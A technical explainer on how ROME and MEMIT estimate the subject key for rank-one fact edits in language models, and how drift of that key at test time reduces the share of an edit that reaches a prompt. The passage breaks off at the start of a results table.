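# Subject keys in rank-one fact editing: how they are estimated and how they drift at test time

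## What a subject key is and how a fact edit uses it

Fact editing changes something that a language model states as true by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining the whole model. It is mainly used to correct errors and update outdated facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT.

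Both methods compute a vector that represents the subject of the fact, called the subject key and written k*, and then change what one part of the network returns for that vector. When the edited model later processes a prompt about the same subject, it computes another vector at the same place in the network, and the edit works as intended only if that vector is close enough to k*.

One edit serves as the example throughout. An unedited GPT model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and the edit is meant to change that completion to "Paris".

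### Where the key sits in a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, splits the subject of the example into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The last subject token is therefore "le".

Each token starts out as a vector that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. The layers of the model then add to this vector one after another:

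h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention, and m(l) is the contribution of the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The running sum is called the residual stream. Only attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately.

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the residual stream holds a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token. The first matrix expands a normalised copy of this vector to 6,400 numbers, the nonlinear function acts on each of them, and the second matrix reduces the result to 1,600. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, note that this fourfold expansion is usual in large language models.

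The key is the 6,400-number vector that comes out of the nonlinearity and goes into the second matrix. The value is what the second matrix returns for that key, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. In the example, ROME takes the key at the token "le" in one middle layer and changes that layer's second matrix so that it returns a value that leads to "Paris". ROME leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

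### The second matrix as an associative memory

The reason for treating a matrix as a place where facts can be stored goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972 on linear associative memories. Put a set of keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values that belong to them as the columns of a matrix V. A matrix W acts as a memory for these pairs if

WK ≈ V

so that multiplying W by any stored key gives back roughly the right value. The best W in the least-squares sense satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Recall is approximate because a matrix that accepts 6,400-number keys can match at most 6,400 linearly independent keys to arbitrary values. Beyond that number the pairs have to share the available room.

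ROME assumes that training has left the second MLP matrix near this least-squares optimum for some unknown set of keys and values. Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier treated each neuron of the MLP as a memory slot. In ROME's linear view, a fact instead corresponds to a direction in key space, spread over many neurons.

### Why the last subject token and the middle layers

Meng and colleagues chose the location of the edit with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same factual prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise corrupts the vectors of the subject tokens, so the model mostly loses the answer. The third run repeats the corruption but restores selected internal vectors to their values from the first run. If the right answer comes back, the restored vectors carried information that the answer depends on.

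On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token, over a window of ten middle layers, recovered up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6 points. The authors concluded that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored properties of the subject once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention later carries these properties to the end of the prompt. They then tried ROME at different combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, which became the default for GPT-2 XL.

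The decisive effect isn't always at the last subject token. In the same paper, the traces for "Mitsubishi Electric" showed it at "Mitsubishi", and those for "Windows Media Player" showed it at "Windows". ROME still takes its key from the last subject token in these cases.

The argument for the choice of layer is weaker than that for the choice of token. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each at a range of layers, and found that edits did not work better in the layer where tracing locates the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. They still credited causal tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, since ROME performs better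 there on average, but they cautioned that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families. In GPT and most Llama models, the early MLP layers at the last subject token again had the large effects. In models built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers also had large effects.

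The evidence for attention's importance depends on the test. When Choe and colleagues held the most influential attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in its corrupted state, the restoration effect fell by only 8.25%, against 83.55% for the corresponding MLP layer. Attention appeared important again when they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. They recommend that editing methods for such models target attention more than MLPs, but their experiments did not include any edits. Editing through the subject key may well give less complete control over a fact in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but tracing alone can't establish whether it does.

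### How ROME writes the new fact

ROME has three steps.

1. Compute the subject key k*. The editor runs the model on several short texts that end with the subject, reads the key at the last subject token each time, and takes the average. The short random texts placed before the subject form the prefix set.
2. Find the target value v*. This is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP output at "le". An optimiser searches for it while the weights stay fixed, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
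3. Change the second matrix so that it returns v* for k*, and disturb its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

W is the original second matrix and Ŵ is the edited one. Wk* is the value the original matrix returns for the subject key, so v* − Wk* is the correction the edit must add. C is the preservation covariance, an estimate of the average of kkᵀ over keys k from ordinary reference text (Wikipedia in the original work). C⁻¹ is its inverse, ᵀ turns a column vector into a row, and the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is a single number.

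Multiplying both sides of the formula by k* shows that the edited matrix maps the subject key exactly to the target value. The product (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* cancels the denominator, leaving Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

The formula follows from the associative-memory view. ROME finds the matrix Ŵ that minimises the total squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² on the old pairs, subject to Ŵk* = v*. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk*ᵀ. The old keys appear only in the product KKᵀ, so an editor who does not know the individual keys can still make the edit by substituting C for KKᵀ. The scale of C cancels because C appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

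The added term is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit can therefore change the layer's output only along the direction v* − Wk*. For a key other than k*, the output changes by a multiple of v* − Wk* that depends on how the key relates to k* and C.

A rank-one edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits, each with its own subject key.

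### How MEMIT differs

MEMIT starts from the same view of the matrix but gives up the exact condition. It minimises the squared error on the old pairs and on all the new pairs together, so that a large number of edits can share one update. If the columns of K₁ are the new subject keys and the columns of V₁ the values they should return, the change to the matrix is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

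The number λ sets how strongly the method protects old associations against new ones. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J. They found that higher values preserved the original behaviour better but made the edits less reliable.

For a single new fact the expression simplifies to

Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (λ + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is ROME's update with λ added to the denominator. The change has the same direction and depends on the key in the same way, but it is smaller, so the matrix's output for the key falls short of v*. Gupta and colleagues argue more generally that both methods optimise the same objective, with memorisation as a strict condition in ROME and as a least-squares term in MEMIT.

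MEMIT also differs in spreading each edit over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a residual-stream vector for the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 supplies about a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. Each layer has its own subject key, again averaged over a prefix set. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer because the edit changes the input to later layers. Gupta and colleagues treat this spreading as a separate procedure that could be combined with ROME's exact condition or left out of MEMIT.

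### Test sets and scores

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME, contains 21,919 records. Each specifies a false fact to insert, to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true one. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older set of questions with true answers, which researchers use to test whether an editor can insert correct information.

Three scores are usual:

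- Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the edit prompt itself, which on CounterFact means that "Paris" becomes more probable than "Seattle".
- Generalisation applies the same test to rewordings of the edit prompt.
- Locality, which many papers call specificity or neighbourhood score, is the share of prompts about other subjects that keep their correct answer, for example other landmarks that really are in Seattle.

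The CounterFact score only compares two probabilities, so an edit can succeed without the model saying "Paris". zsRE is a stricter test because the new answer has to be the model's top prediction.

On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100% efficacy, 96.4% generalisation and 75.4% locality; the unedited model scored 78.1% on locality. Gupta and colleagues later compared a more stable version of ROME with MEMIT, making single edits in a single layer. Generalisation on GPT-2 XL was 97.9% for both methods. On Llama 2 7B, it was 96.7% for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT.

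With many edits, the order reverses and MEMIT generalises better than ROME. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 88.6% generalisation for MEMIT and 50.4% for ROME applied to one fact after another.

### What can move the key

In GPT models, as in the Llama and Qwen models above, attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The key at "le" therefore depends on "The", "Space", "Need", "le" and any text before them, but not on the words after the subject. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce exactly the same key at "le", as long as the text before the subject is the same and the subject splits into the same tokens.

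Text before the subject can affect the key in more than one way. The attention layers below the edited layer mix information from earlier tokens into the vector at "le". In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's own attention does too, because it runs before the MLP. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so only attention in the lower layers affects the key. Earlier text also moves the subject to a later position, which can change the key in GPT-2 because the model adds a position embedding to each token's initial vector.

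The test-time key, k′, is the key the edited model computes when it processes an actual prompt. Key drift is the difference between k′ and the k* that the editor used. Meng and colleagues expected the key to vary with the preceding text, and gave this as their reason for averaging over a prefix set. The ROME edit itself causes no drift at the layer it changes, because the model computes the key before it reaches the second matrix. A prompt's key at that layer is therefore the same before and after the edit. With MEMIT, this is true only at the lowest edited layer.

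Rewordings change the text before the subject in different ways. One CounterFact record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, with the edit prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". A rewording in the same record starts with "Gazi University", which removes the words before the subject and so changes the key. Another record, about the American football player Percy Snow, puts an unrelated sentence about the Indomalayan realm before the question. Hase and colleagues describe such additions as deliberate, since irrelevant text should not affect the answer.

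Generalisation on CounterFact is thus partly a test of how well an edit tolerates key drift, but an indirect one, because an edit can also fail on a reworded question when the key is unchanged. For instance, the later layers may not turn the new value into "Paris" when the question takes a different form. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the keys.

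## How much of an edit reaches a prompt whose key has shifted

ROME adds a rank-one term to one matrix, so one line of algebra gives the edited layer's output for any key, not only k*. From that output we can compute, for each prompt, the fraction of the written change that the layer produces.

### The edit share under ROME

Multiplying the edited matrix by a test-time key k′ gives

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + β(v* − Wk*), with β = k*ᵀC⁻¹k′ / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

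The numerator of β is the whitened similarity of the two keys, meaning their inner product weighted by the inverse of the preservation covariance. The literature has no common name for β, so "edit share" is just a descriptive label used here. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive the same ratio in *Knowledge in Superposition*, but use it to calculate how much an edit to one subject disturbs the others.

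When β = 1, the layer adds the whole correction v* − Wk*, which leads to "Paris" in the Space Needle edit. When β is near 0, the layer behaves as it did before the edit, which is right for a prompt about another landmark but a failure for one about the Space Needle. When β is negative, the layer subtracts part of the correction and pushes the output away from "Paris".

A share above 1 means that the layer adds more than the intended correction. This isn't unusual, because k* is the average of the keys in the prefix set. The shares of those keys therefore average exactly 1, so if any share is below 1, at least one other must be above 1.

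If d = k′ − k* is the key drift, the same identity becomes

Ŵk′ = v* + Wd + (β − 1)(v* − Wk*), with β − 1 = k*ᵀC⁻¹d / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The term Wd is the ordinary variation that the unedited layer also shows when the text before the subject changes. The last term is the gain or loss in the edit itself. It depends only on the whitened similarity between d and k*. A GPT-2 XL key can move in 6,400 independent directions, and 6,399 of them can be chosen to leave the share unchanged. A large drift may therefore leave the edit intact, though even a small one can remove much of it if the direction is wrong.

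The search for the target value does not account for this loss. Meng and colleagues optimise v* over prompts with random prefixes, but they insert the candidate value directly as the MLP's output for every prompt. The prompts therefore get the full v* during the search, but v* plus the two error terms after the edit.

### Why cosine similarity can hide drift

Suppose keys had only two components and C = diag(4, 1), so the first has a mean square of 4 in the reference text and the second a mean square of 1. The inverse of C is diag(1/4, 1), so whitened similarity gives the second component four times the weight of the first.

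Take k* = (2, 1) and k′ = (2, 0.2). The denominator of β is 2·2/4 + 1·1 = 2 and the numerator is 2·2/4 + 1·0.2 = 1.2, so β = 0.6 and the prompt loses 40% of the correction. The ordinary cosine between the two keys is 0.93, which looks like a close match. Other test-time keys, with the same k* and C, give:

| Test-time key | Cosine with k* | Edit share β |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.93 | 0.60 |
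| (1.2, 1) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| (3, 0.5) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1.5) | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| (2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| (2, −1.5) | 0.45 | −0.25 |

The keys (2, 0.2) and (1.2, 1) are equally far from k*, but the first loses twice as much of the edit because it moved in the direction in which keys vary less across the reference text. The key (3, 0.5) is further from k* than either of them but still receives the full edit.

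Cosine also ignores length. A key of (4, 2) has a cosine of exactly 1 with k* but an edit share of 2. Whitening the keys first doesn't remove this problem, because the edit share β equals the whitened cosine times the ratio of the key's whitened length to that of k*. For the key (2, 0.2), the whitened cosine is 0.83 and the length ratio is 0.72, so β is about 0.6.

The share also depends on which of the two keys the edit was written to. An edit written to (2, 0.2) would reach a prompt with the key (2, 1) at a share of 1.15.

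### The smaller share under MEMIT

MEMIT's least-squares update falls short of the target value even for k*, and a short derivation shows by how much. Write C₀ for λC, the covariance multiplied by MEMIT's preservation weight. For a single new fact in a single layer, the change to the matrix is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹

The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a rank-one term. With s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*, it reads

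(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = C₀⁻¹ − C₀⁻¹k*k*ᵀC₀⁻¹ / (1 + s)

Multiplying from the left by k*ᵀ turns the right-hand side into k*ᵀC₀⁻¹ − s·k*ᵀC₀⁻¹/(1 + s), which simplifies to k*ᵀC₀⁻¹/(1 + s). The share for a test-time key is therefore

k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k′ / (1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*) = β · s/(1 + s)

Drift has the same proportional effect as in ROME. The extra factor s/(1 + s) is always below 1 and applies to every prompt, including one whose key is exactly k*.

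The definition of C gives a rough size for this factor. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the reference keys equals the number of components in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With the usual λ of 15,000, a subject key of average whitened length has s ≈ 1.09, so one layer writes about 52% of the intended change. Subject keys that are unusual compared with the reference text have a larger s, so the layer writes a larger share of the change.

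Spreading the edit over several layers recovers part of the shortfall, because MEMIT recalculates what is still missing before it edits each layer. If each of GPT-J's six edited layers received only half of its portion, about 77% of the intended change would be in place after the last layer, ignoring interactions between the edited layers. The recalculation does not correct for drift on other prompts. A prompt with β = 0.6 at every layer would get about 46% of the intended change.

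### What other edits add

When a batch contains several facts, a prompt receives some of each correction. If rᵢ is the correction for edit i, MEMIT adds the sum of wᵢrᵢ to the layer's output, with the weights

w = (I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k′

where the columns of K₁ are the subject keys of the batch. If these keys have no whitened similarity to each other, each weight reduces to the single-edit share.

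Suppose instead that a batch has two edits, each with s = 1, and that the similarity between their keys on the same scale is 0.5. A prompt with exactly the first key then gets 47% of the first edit's correction and 13% of the second's. If the first edit were made alone, the prompt would get 50% of that edit's correction. If the two keys are identical, as they can be when the batch changes two facts about one subject, the prompt gets a third of each correction.

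Gupta and colleagues derived a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, that requires the exact target value at every subject key in the batch, so the other edits add nothing there. But when subject keys are similar, a small drift away from them can change the result a lot. For example, two subject keys might have whitened length 1 and a similarity of 0.9. If drift lowers a prompt's similarity to its own subject's key from 1 to 0.9 and raises its similarity to the other key from 0.9 to 1, the prompt gets all of the other subject's correction and none of its own. The formula inverts the matrix of similarities between subject keys, and Gupta and colleagues found that this matrix was often so close to singular that they added 0.1 to its diagonal.

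Such overlap is a practical problem when an editor breaks a long text into segments and writes each as a separate edit. *AnyEdit++* (2026) reports that neighbouring fixed-length segments often had very similar keys in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so edits overwrote one another. Splitting the text at surprising words made the keys more distinct. The paper compares keys by ordinary cosine similarity, which is only indirect evidence of how much they overlap after whitening.

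When ROME edits are made one after another, each later edit adds a share of its correction to every earlier subject. Hu and colleagues point out that early edits therefore accumulate the most interference. They calculated this share for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were near zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs with clearly non-zero values.

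The most striking pair Hu and colleagues report is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, with a ratio above 0.95 in the first layer of four models. They attribute such cases to related knowledge. It seems at least as likely that the ratio is high simply because the two names end in the same letters, since the first-layer vector at the last token still mostly reflects that token. Another of their pairs, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", also shares its ending. ROME normally edits middle layers, where shared endings should matter less.

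### Bounds for equivalent and unrelated prompts

Knowing what share of an edit reaches a prompt isn't enough to tell whether the answer changes. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to derive how similar a prompt's key must be to the edited key for the edit to work, and how similar an unrelated key can be before the edit does damage.

They compare the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible answers. Let ε₁ be the old answer's lead over the new one before the edit, and ε₂ the lead that the new answer should have afterwards. A lead of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of roughly 90% if only two answers compete. Yan and colleagues assume that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. With W_V for that layer's value matrix and w_new and w_old for the output vectors of the two answers, a successful edit has to satisfy

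(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V(v* − Wk*) > ε₁ + ε₂

For a prompt with another key, they take the retrieved value to be b·v*, where b = k′ᵀC⁻¹k*. This leads to a minimum for every prompt that refers to the same fact:

b ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ · ‖v*‖)

and a maximum for every unrelated prompt:

|b| ≤ ε₃ / (max‖w − w_new‖ · ‖W_V‖ · ‖v*‖)

Here ε₃ is the amount by which the unrelated prompt's original answer leads the edit's new answer, and the maximum runs over the output vectors w of all possible answers.

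The retrieved value b·v* does not match the exact identity for ROME. At k′ = k* it equals v* multiplied by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, although ROME forces the layer to return v* itself. Yan and colleagues divide by this factor when they report measured similarities, which turns b into β, but βv* is still incomplete. At β = 0 it is the zero vector, while the layer returns its old output Wk′. If the old output hardly changes between the two keys, the true result is close to (1 − β)Wk* + βv*, so the old value returns as β approaches 0. An earlier result in the same paper describes an edit as a patch on top of existing values, but the bounds omit those values.

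With the exact identity, the condition for an equivalent prompt becomes

β(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V(v* − Wk*) > ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is now the old answer's lead on that particular prompt. What matters is how far the correction v* − Wk* points towards the new answer. The length of v* does not measure this, since a long v* that equals Wk* changes nothing.

The two bounds also differ in logical strength. Yan and colleagues replace an inner product by the product of the lengths, which is the largest value it can take. On their assumptions, the minimum is therefore necessary but does not guarantee success, because the value may point in an unhelpful direction. The maximum is the reverse: staying below it protects an unrelated answer, but many prompts could exceed it without harm. (The inequality from which they derive the maximum has the two answers the wrong way round, but the absolute value in the final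 bound makes this harmless.)

The assumption of one attention path is harder to check. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification and justify it by saying that this path is the most direct route to the output. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) partly supports the assumption. In edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B models, attention supplied most of the added support for the new answer, while MLP layers contributed modestly in Llama 2 and very little in GPT-2 XL. However, that finding covers attention in many layers, not a single one. The attention weight on the subject can also change with the prompt. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the same correction adds only half as much to the new answer's score. The bounds are best read as a description of the direction of each effect, not as numbers that an editor could calculate in advance.

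### Why the answer changes at a threshold

The correction at the edited layer is proportional to β, but the model's top answer changes only when the new answer's score overtakes the old one's. In the simplified picture, suppose the full correction (β = 1) would raise the new answer's score by G relative to the old answer's. The new answer then leads by βG − ε₁, where ε₁ is the old answer's lead without the correction, so the new answer overtakes the old one when β exceeds ε₁/G.

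Suppose "Seattle" leads by 3 before the edit and the full correction adds 9 in favour of "Paris". The answer changes once more than a third of the correction reaches the prompt. At β = 0.6, the prompt loses 40% of the correction, but "Paris" still leads by 2.4, which gives it about 92% of the probability if only these two answers compete. If the full correction added only 4, "Paris" would lead by 1 at a full share, but "Seattle" would still lead by 0.6 at β = 0.6.

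The later layers are nonlinear, so real models need not follow this straight line. Still, Gupta and colleagues' comparison of single edits in one layer of Llama 2 7B fits the general pattern. On rewordings, the new answer's average lead in probability was 57.8 percentage points with MEMIT and 68.7 with ROME. The two methods differed less in generalisation, by five points. In Yan and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, long unrelated text reduced the share of the edit that reached the prompt to between 0.2 and 0.9, yet ROME still succeeded on about 90% of such prompts.

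Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured tolerance by adding random noise to target values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recording how large the noise could become before the new answer was no longer reliable. The average limit was 92.9 for separate edits but only 23.3 when one target value had to encode several facts about the same subject. They attribute the drop to the optimisation, in which the facts pull the value in nearly perpendicular directions. Changing the form of the prompt, for example from a statement to an instruction, moved the edit's contribution to the output by 26.1 on average, even though the keys had cosines of 0.88 to 0.92. Since 26.1 exceeds 23.3, they conclude that the change of form pushes these joint edits past their limit.

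The comparison is weaker than it looks because drift and random noise change the written correction in different directions. When an edit rests on a single key, drift changes the correction only along v* − Wk*, the direction that separates the old answer from the new. Random noise spreads over all 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's residual stream and typically has only about a sixtieth of its length along any one of them. A value that survives noise of size 92.9 could well fail under a much smaller loss of edit share, even though the two figures have the same unit. The fall from 92.9 to 23.3 is better evidence because it compares two quantities of the same kind.

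Liu and colleagues' mathematical explanation also conflicts with the identity. They assume that the drift has almost no whitened similarity with the edited keys, and then argue that C⁻¹ greatly magnifies the drift's effect. If that similarity were zero, the share would not change and the deviation they measured would be zero. Their experiment with a different C is evidence that does not depend on this derivation.

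### The cost of a larger target value

An editor can make an edit more tolerant of a shifted key by choosing a target value further from the old one in the direction of the new answer. Doubling G halves the share of the edit that must reach the prompt to change the answer. Yan and colleagues found that ROME's edited values in Llama 2 7B were much longer than the original ones, as one would expect if a strong correction is necessary.

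A single ROME edit also changes the output for an unrelated key kₒ by βₒ(v* − Wk*), where βₒ is that key's share of the correction, so doubling the correction doubles the disturbance. *SUIT* (2025) measures this disturbance directly in Llama 3 by comparing the MLP's output before and after editing, at the last token of subjects that the edits should not affect. Its method, which restricts keys and corrections to selected subspaces, disturbed these outputs least.

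If G is about the same on both prompts, a target value has to satisfy βG > ε₁ for the edited subject and βₒG < ε₃ for the unrelated one. Suppose both leads, ε₁ and ε₃, are 3. If the shares are β = 0.6 and βₒ = 0.2, any G between 5 and 15 works. If drift reduces β to 0.15, G has to be above 20 for the edit to succeed and below 15 to spare the unrelated subject. No target value can do both, because a larger correction doesn't change the ratio between the two shares.

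## Choosing the prefixes and averaging the key

Every prompt's share depends on the subject key k*, so changing k* can change the ratio between two prompts' shares. For a given subject, model and layer, the editor controls k* by choosing the prefixes.

### The procedure in the papers

For ROME, Meng and colleagues have the model generate 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and place each before the subject. The subject key is the average over these texts:

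k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

where xⱼ is a prefix, s is the subject and k(·) is the key at the last subject token. The search for the target value uses the same sequences, this time in front of the whole edit prompt. A kind of context that is missing from the prefix set is therefore missing from both halves of the edit.

Meng and colleagues average over prefixes the same way each time MEMIT recomputes its keys for the next layer. The new keys include the effect of earlier edits on the prefix texts, but not on other prompts. If a prompt receives less of the layer 3 correction than the prefix texts do, its layer 4 key can move further from the recomputed one.

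### The prefix set in code

The formula leaves several practical choices open. In one implementation, *rome main*, a file from an online demo of the editing toolkit EasyEdit, the model continues five English openings: "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You". The user sets the number of texts to generate and their maximum length, and the code divides that number equally among the openings, rounding down. It adds a full stop to each generated text, even if the text breaks off mid-sentence. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024), a study of faults in ROME's original code, gives "Therefore, I like." and "He is a." as examples of such prefixes.

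The list of texts in the demo also contains the bare prompt, which does not appear in the paper's formula. The companion file *compute u* takes a plain mean over the whole list, so with N generated prefixes the bare key has a weight of 1/(N + 1). With 50 prefixes, that would be about 2%. (The code uses the bare key a second time when it computes the correction, which causes a separate problem.)

The demo generates one set of prefixes and reuses it for every edit in the session. If the user loads a different model, the code still uses the prefixes that the first model wrote. More importantly, an unrepresentative draw of prefixes affects every edit in the session, so testing thousands of edits doesn't average the error out. An editor would have to repeat the whole test with new prefix sets to see how much the draw matters.

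Unlike ROME, the demo uses the entire prompt in place of the subject, so it takes the key for "The Space Needle is in the city of" at the final "of" instead of at "le", the last token of the subject. That key depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the subject, and the edit no longer acts at the subject token.

Definitions of the key also differ in whether other words can come between the prefix and the subject. In Meng and colleagues' formula, the subject directly follows the prefix. *Rebuilding ROME* puts the whole edit prompt after the prefix, and Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, similarly describe MEMIT's key as determined by the subject and the part of the sentence before it. The two definitions agree for the Space Needle edit, because the prompt begins with the subject, but not for "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Under the second definition, "The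 headquarters of" precedes the subject in every text, so averaging over any number of prefixes leaves the influence of those words in the key, even though a question that begins with "Gazi University" doesn't have them before the subject.

The shared prefix set is also why two edits about one subject can have identical keys. Dong and colleagues made 100 edits to GPT-J in one batch, all about a person called John Smith, and MEMIT succeeded on 27% of them. When each edit had a different subject, it succeeded on all 100. Longer or more varied prefixes would not separate the John Smith keys, because the keys would still be computed from the same texts.

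### What the average guarantees

Take the two-component example again, with C = diag(4, 1), and suppose the prefix set has only two texts, with keys (2, 1.6) and (2, 0.4). Their average is (2, 1). Whitened similarity then gives:

- for (2, 1.6), a share of (1 + 1.6)/2 = 1.3
- for (2, 0.4), a share of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7

The mean share is exactly 1 for any prefix set. The edited layer's mean output over the set is exactly v*, because the second matrix is linear.

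Neither fact guarantees the new answer on every text. If "Seattle" leads by 3 before the edit and the full correction adds 4 in favour of "Paris", the first text ends with "Paris" ahead by 2.2 and the second with "Seattle" ahead by 0.2. With a correction of 9, "Paris" leads on both.

The editor has only a sample of prefixes, so the mean share over new prompts of the same kind isn't exactly 1. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) works out the mean share when the written key differs from the true mean of the whitened keys by a vector at right angles to that mean. If r is the squared length of this error divided by the squared length of the true mean, the average share over new prompts is 1/(1 + r).

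If a single prefix has r = 1, new prompts receive half of the correction on average. Averaging over n independent prefixes divides the expected squared error by n, which raises the share to roughly 1/(1 + 1/n), or 0.91 for 10 prefixes and 0.98 for 50. By this calculation, using more than 50 prefixes of the same kind adds little unless their keys vary very widely.

Even when the mean is estimated perfectly, some prompts have shares above 1 and others below. Guo and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to bound how many fall below a given threshold. In the example, the shares have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the answer changes once the share reaches one third, the inequality guarantees that the edit succeeds on at least 83% of prompts, whatever the distribution's shape.

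### Sampling error and distribution shift

Now suppose that users reach the model through a chat interface, where keys centre on (2, 0.2) rather than on the prefix set's centre of (2, 1). With unlimited prefixes, the written key is exactly (2, 1), and a prompt whose key is at the chat centre receives 0.6 of the correction.

As the number of prefixes grows, the chat prompt's share converges to 0.6 rather than 1. If the second component of the prefix keys has a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the example with two texts, then with 10 prefixes an average one standard error too high or too low gives a share of 0.51 or 0.70. With 50 prefixes, the range narrows to between 0.56 and 0.64.

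Guo and colleagues put the two errors into one bound. Let μ_P be the mean whitened key that the prefix procedure would produce with unlimited texts, μ_Q the mean for the prompts that users actually write, and Σ the covariance of the whitened prefix keys. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n prefixes,

average share ≥ 1 − 3η, where η = (‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ + √(tr Σ / (nδ))) / ‖μ_Q‖

The square-root term is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ is the distribution shift, which does not depend on n. The bound is too loose to predict actual shares. In the chat example, it is about −1.4 with unlimited prefixes, while the true share is 0.6. It is still useful for showing that a larger prefix set can reduce only the sampling error.

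An editor can reduce the shift only by changing which prefixes are in the set. If half of them came from the chat condition, the average key would be (2, 0.6). The chat centre would then receive 0.82 of the correction and the original centre 1.18. No single key gives both exactly 1, so the mix of prefixes determines which kind of prompt comes closer to 1.

Short continuations of five common English words are unlikely to include several kinds of text that precede subjects in practice:

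- Role markers. An instruction-tuned model receives each message inside a chat template, which adds markers for the user and the assistant along with other special tokens.
- Long passages. A prefix of at most ten tokens leaves the subject near the beginning of the text, while a document can mention it thousands of tokens in.
- Other languages. A French article may well contain the English name "Space Needle".
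- Code. A subject can appear as a string in a program or as an entry in a data file.
- Text about the subject. The model writes the prefixes before it knows which fact the editor will change, so a prefix about Seattle or its towers could only arise by chance.

Because of the full stop after the prefix, the subject always starts a new sentence in the prefixed texts, unless the edit prompt itself has words before the subject. The texts therefore also exclude the common case of a subject that comes later in a sentence, as in "We had lunch near the Space Needle".

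### Evidence for short, generic prefixes

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues tested whether prefixes help. They made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits on each of two models, first with the averaged key throughout the update formula and then with the bare key throughout. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Key | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
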